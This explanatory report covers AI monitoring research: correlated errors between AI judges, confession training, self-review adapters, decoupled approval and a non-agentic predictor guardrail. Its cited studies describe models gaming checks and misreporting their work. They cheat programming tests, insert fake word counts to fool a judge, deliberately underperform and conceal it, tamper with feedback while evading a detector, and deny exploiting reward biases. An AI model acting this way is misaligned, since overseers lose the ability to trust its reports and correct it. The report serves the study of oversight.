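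In a separate comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. These findings are correlations, and the researchers acknowledge that proving a cause would require making a model less similar without making it worse. They measured similarity on multiple-choice questions, and answering those is a different task from monitoring an agent at work.

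Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, explain how shared mistakes distort the marks when one model judges another. If the judge would give the same wrong answer as the model it is marking, it marks that answer correct. It therefore overrates models weaker than itself, especially those from the same developer, and underrates stronger ones whose correct answers differ from its own. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random.

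Choosing a monitor from another model family still helps. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models as both solvers and checkers of problems. Checkers improved results most when they and the solver came from different families, and least when they checked their own answers. The more a checker's solutions resembled the solver's, the more wrong answers it accepted.

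### Two checkers that miss the same faults

Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss a given fault 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If the misses are correlated, the joint rate is

0.1² + correlation × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.01 + 0.09 × correlation

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) provide recent correlations for this formula in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They asked models to pick the better of two answers and recorded when each model was wrong. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The correlation between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight models (which anyone can download) was only 0.07.

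| Correlation of misses | Both monitors miss | Faults missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.0% | 10 |
| 0.07 (leading and small open-weight model) | 1.6% | 16 |
| 0.56 (three leading models) | 6.0% | 60 |
| 1 (identical misses) | 10% | 100 |

The first monitor misses 100 of 1,000 faults. An independent second monitor would catch 90 of those, but one whose errors had a correlation of 0.56 with the first's would catch only 40. The measured correlations cover all errors in choosing between answers, so they are only a rough guide to how often two monitors would miss the same fault in an agent's work.

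Adding more models of the same kind soon stops helping. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by a standard formula the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39)). When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. The best single judge did about as well as the whole panel or better. The three most similar pairs each paired models from different companies, including Claude and Gemini.

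Human judges seem to differ from one another more than AI models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

### A weaker monitor that makes different mistakes

Small open-weight models make different mistakes from leading ones partly because they make many more. The small models that Hossain and colleagues tested answered only 66% of the same 400 questions correctly. A model like that would be a bad choice as the only monitor, however independent it was.

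A weaker monitor can still be the better second monitor if its misses are less correlated with the first monitor's. Suppose a strong monitor misses 10% of faults, a weak one misses 30%, and their misses have a correlation of 0.07. About 4.0% of faults then get past both, compared with 6.0% for two strong monitors whose misses have a correlation of 0.56. At these correlations, the weak monitor would have to miss about half of all faults before a second strong one became the better choice.

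The drawback is false alarms. If the weak monitor wrongly flags 20% of sound work and an agent takes 1,000 actions, 10 of them faulty, someone has to look into 198 false alarms. Letting monitors vote reduces false alarms, but weak monitors can then outvote strong ones. In Hossain and colleagues' main test, a majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of six leading and five small models. On a set of safety questions, where the leading models were less accurate, the mixed panel was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the three leading models.

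The competence a monitor needs also depends on the task. Lu and colleagues found that checking helped most in mathematics and logic puzzles. Anyone who knows the rules can check a completed sudoku, even if they couldn't have solved it. Checking a factual claim, though, takes much the same knowledge as making it. A weak monitor might therefore detect that an agent has deleted files it was told to keep, but miss a subtle flaw in encryption software.

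A monitor can also fall behind as the policy model improves. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the judge was a smaller, frozen model, so training could not reward it for the policy model's success. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems by itself. The policy model started slightly below that and soon passed it.

Before choosing a pair of monitors, a developer could collect 100 real faults made by the policy model and count how many both monitors miss. If each monitor misses 10%, both should miss about one fault if their misses are independent, and about six if their misses have a correlation of 0.56. The sample is too small to measure the correlation precisely, but it would usually reveal an overlap that large.

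## Training a model to report honestly with a separate reward

A monitor model has access only to what the policy model writes and does, so a developer might also ask the policy model to report its own misconduct. Ordinary training discourages this, because a model usually scores worse if it admits to cheating than if it hides it. Constantin (2026) reported in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* that OpenAI had disclosed six cases of its models hiding mistakes and making up data. Several designs are meant to separate the reward for honest reporting from the reward for the task.

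### How confessions work

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the main attempt. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output, called a confession, after its answer:

1. The model answers the user. Ordinary training scores answers on a mixture of correctness, style, helpfulness, safety and other qualities.
2. An instruction from the developer asks for a report on that answer.
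3. The model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or judgement calls.
4. A separate reward model scores the report for completeness and accuracy.
5. The training algorithm applies that score to the report alone, so an admission neither lowers nor raises the reward for the answer.

VentureBeat's *The truth serum for AI* reports that the researchers compare the separate reward to the Catholic Church's seal of confession. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, a quarter of the training episodes trained the confession instead of the answer.

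Suppose a model cheats on a programming task by writing code that passes the tests without doing the job, and earns a task reward of 1. A judge then gives the model's report 1 point if it accepts the report as honest and 0 if it doesn't. The judge accepts 90% of truthful admissions and 50% of false denials.

| | Average reward for admitting | Average reward for denying | Best report |
|---|---|---|---|
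| Admitting costs the task reward | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | Denial |
| Admitting doesn't affect the task reward | 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | Admission |

In general, if the judge accepts true admissions with probability *a* and false denials with probability *f*, and admitting lowers the task reward by *L*, then admitting earns more reward when *a* − *f* > *L*. Separating the rewards sets *L* to zero. Admitting then earns more even if the judge is quite easy to fool, as long as it accepts true admissions more often than false denials. Cheating still earns its reward of 1, so the method reveals misconduct without discouraging it.

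Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that the judge will usually meet this condition because telling the truth is easier than inventing an elaborate lie. A model might have a 10% chance of solving a problem and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so it earns more reward by cheating. But it can then easily show how it cheated, and the judge only has to check the fault the model points out, not search the whole answer. They compare confessions to an anonymous tip line where informants can report their own wrongdoing and keep what they gained from it.

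### How often the model confessed

OpenAI tested the model on tasks that were designed to induce misconduct and differed from those in its confession training. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That percentage is out of all cases, including those without misconduct. A personal blog post, *OpenAI's Confessions Paper Has a Blind Spot. Here's What Fills It*, puts the average confession rate at about 74% when the model did misbehave. The two figures are compatible. If a model misbehaves in 170 of 1,000 cases and confesses in 126 of them, it fails to confess in 44, which is 4.4% of all cases but 26% of those with misconduct.

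*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model confessed to at least half of its misconduct in 11 of 12 tests. In the tests for made-up facts, it made something up and admitted it in 39.2% of cases, and made something up without admitting it in 2.9%. In another 11%, it confessed to making something up when it hadn't.

One test had a hidden rule that the model would lose its knowledge if it scored above 50%. The model deliberately got half the questions wrong and concealed this in its answer, but then confessed that "we sabotaged half of them".

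The most informative experiment used a weak judge for both the answers and the confessions. The task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that weren't 12 words long, which often fooled the judge. As training went on, the judge caught fewer of these bad answers, but the model's confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly every failure. The second row of the table predicts this result. But a wrong word count is easy to check once someone points it out, so the experiment tested the method where it should work best.

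OpenAI's summary gives no figure for how confession training affects the quality of the main answers. The separate confession score does not directly reward the model for changing those answers, but training on it changes the weights that produce them, so some effect is possible.

### Is the improvement due to honesty?

In January 2026, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had behaved well, training made little difference, because the model rarely accused itself falsely even before training. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was more likely to state that it had failed an objective and less likely to say it was unsure. Results on the test for deliberate underperformance got worse, mostly in borderline cases where the model admitted giving wrong answers but not why it gave them.

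This improvement could come from greater thoroughness as much as greater honesty. The tests tempted the model to misbehave in its answers, but they don't seem to have given it much reason to lie in its confessions. A stronger test would start with a model that lies when questioned.

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 to report honestly by giving it examples to imitate instead of a separate reward. The examples were 770 short exchanges in which it answered a school-level question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer was right. They then gave it long tasks with a secret goal, such as booking only American Airlines flights despite the cost, and told it to keep the goal confidential. Before training, the model always denied having a secret goal. Afterwards it nearly always admitted to one, and it made false admissions no more than 1%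 of the time. It pursued the secret goals as successfully as before.

So a habit of admitting small errors can carry over to much more serious matters. But the secret goals were written in the model's instructions, where it could read them. A goal acquired in training might be harder for a model to report.

OpenAI said it planned to train confessions on a larger scale, but apparently hasn't published the results. Because the judge doesn't need to know the right answer, Barak and colleagues think developers could add confessions to all of a model's reinforcement learning (training by reward), not only to special safety exercises.

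### When the judge is wrong

The condition *a* > *f* is most likely to fail where a fault is hard to see. On LessWrong, a forum where Barak, Wu and colleagues also posted their article, a commenter raised the case of a model that tampers with a measurement. If the model reports in its confession that nothing was wrong, checking the confession is as hard as checking the original work. Training may then favour reports that match what a human would conclude from the visible evidence, whether or not those reports are true. The commenter still expected confessions to help against blatant cheating by early advanced systems.

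A judge can also be too suspicious. In *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026), models used a verified record to decide whether a source of reward reports was honest. Qwen 72B identified every lying source but cleared honest ones only 42% to 62% of the time, depending on the situation. A confession judge with this weakness would reject many truthful reports of good behaviour. If it also readily accepted false confessions, training would teach the model to confess to things it hadn't done.

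The developer can also undo the separation by using confessions to find bad behaviour and train it away. A model that confesses would then lose reward for what it admitted, and *L* would no longer be zero. ML Safety Newsletter warns that this kind of training selects for dishonest, malicious models as well as honest, benign ones. It is safer to use confessions to repair the faulty test that the model exploited, since this removes the reward for cheating whether or not a particular model confesses.

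### Shared weights and faults a model can't recognise

The same model that misbehaved writes the confession, so it can draw on its internal calculations from the original answer, including any that never appeared in its written reasoning. But it is reviewing its own work in the same conversation, which made models more lenient in Khullar and colleagues' experiments.

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) keep the reporter partly separate from the model. They train a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, to review the model's answers honestly. The adapter is active only during the review, so training it can't affect the model's ordinary work.

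Dietz and colleagues tested this on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit fictional biases in its reward and to deny doing so. Without the adapter, the model never admitted to exploiting them. With the best adapter, it flagged 96.6% of the bad answers and passed 95.3% of the clean ones. An ordinary Llama model flagged only 46.1% of the bad answers, but it lacked both inside knowledge and training in reviewing, so the gap doesn't measure the value of inside knowledge alone. Better evidence that inside knowledge mattered is that some reviews named the fictional biases, which an outsider could not have known. The researchers trained each version of the adapter only once.

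A model's access to its own workings does not guarantee that it knows how it behaves. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how models behaved in nine tests and asked them to predict their own results. Asking the models about "capable AI agents in general" produced predictions just as good as asking them about themselves. The questions about themselves also led models to understate harmful behaviour. Predicting future behaviour differs from reporting on an answer just given, but a model's report could likewise describe what AI models typically do instead of what it did.

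According to OpenAI, almost all missed confessions came from confusion, such as when instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. On the three tests for overseers, a separate reward reduces bias but does little about a lack of competence. Confessions also have a fixed structure, so they may not reveal a problem that nobody thought to ask about. Barak and colleagues found that monitors given confessions often did worse than monitors given the model's written reasoning, though some of their tests were poorly suited to confessions.

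A separate report is not enough by itself. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) tested a model on 100 cases in which some data had not yet arrived. The model's answer failed to mention the missing data 73 times. When the model also had to fill in a structured record, the answer failed to mention it 70 or 78 times, depending on the form. An instruction to be honest reduced the number to 9. Any test of confession training therefore needs to compare it with a plain instruction to be honest.

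### Decoupled approval

Confessions keep the task reward from affecting a model's report, but a model might also interfere with the process that delivers its rewards. For example, an assistant trained on users' satisfaction could learn to make its users easier to please. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) separates the action an agent takes from the action it gets feedback on.

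In situation *s*, the agent carries out action *a*, which leads to a new situation *s′*. It also picks a second action, the query *k*, from the same policy but independently of *a*. A supervisor rates how good *k* would be, and that true rating is δ(s, k). If *a* interfered with the feedback, it shifted the rating by some amount c(s′). The agent therefore receives

d = δ(s, k) + c(s′)

In ordinary training, the action the agent takes, *a*, is also the action being scored, *k*, so an action that tampers with the feedback gets credit for the higher score. In decoupled approval, the agent chooses *a* and *k* independently. Tampering by *a* can still shift the score given to *k*, but because the choices are independent, the shift is the same on average for every *k* and doesn't change which one scores best.

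For example, suppose honest work deserves a rating of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to the rating it receives. The agent currently does each half the time, so the average shift is 5.

| Action rated | Ordinary feedback | Decoupled feedback, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 1 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| Tampering | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

Ordinary training favours tampering by 9 points, and decoupled approval favours honest work by 1, which is the true difference.

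Uesato and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated world where agents collected apples and could corrupt their feedback by moving the blocks that stored it. A standard agent tampered in 78% of episodes. One version trained on the supervisor's approval, without decoupling, tampered in 18%. Decoupling cut the rate to 6%, the same as for an agent trained on feedback it could not affect. They also penalised a standard agent whenever a detector flagged tampering. That agent tampered in 84% of episodes, because it learned to move the blocks a little at a time and often escaped detection.

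The mathematical guarantee assumes that tampering shifts every rating by the same amount. If tampering added 10 only to ratings of tampering, it would average 5 under decoupled approval, and honest work would get 1. The supervisor must also judge the long-term effects of an action that the agent may never carry out. In the experiments, a network already trained on the true rewards made these judgments, which a human would find much harder.

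### Scientist AI

A more ambitious proposal is to train a model with no task reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without goals of its own. AI researcher Yoshua Bengio leads the work at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, developed the idea into a formal argument. They call the predictor "disinterested" because its training gives it no stake in the outcomes its predictions bring about. The design has two main parts:

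- **Labelled data:** the training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true". The predictor learns to explain what people write, including their lies and ambitions, instead of imitating it.
- **No reward for consequences:** training scores the predictor on how well it accounts for a fixed set of data. What happens after anyone uses a prediction never affects its training.

Used as a guardrail, the predictor would estimate how much a proposed action raises the odds of a specified harm, compared with doing nothing. Suppose the chance of harm is 0.01% if the system does nothing and 1% if it acts. The odds rise about a hundredfold, so a guardrail with a tenfold limit would block the action.

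Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To allow a serious harm, the predictor would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Few possible predictors do that, and training doesn't reward it. If a disaster required ten independent underestimates, each with a one-in-ten chance, the chance of all ten would be one in 10 billion.

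The argument doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, or the safety of a larger agent that uses the predictor. The paper specifies what the data labelling must achieve but doesn't give a complete method for achieving it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that the team's immediate goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models.

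A developer could also give such a guardrail a stake by accident. Suppose it trains ten versions and keeps the one that blocks the fewest profitable actions. No version earned any reward for its consequences, but the developer has still selected the one most likely to understate harm. Bengio and colleagues' requirements forbid this, because the results of using one predictor must not influence the choice of the next. The developer would have to follow that rule even when a more lenient guardrail would be more profitable.
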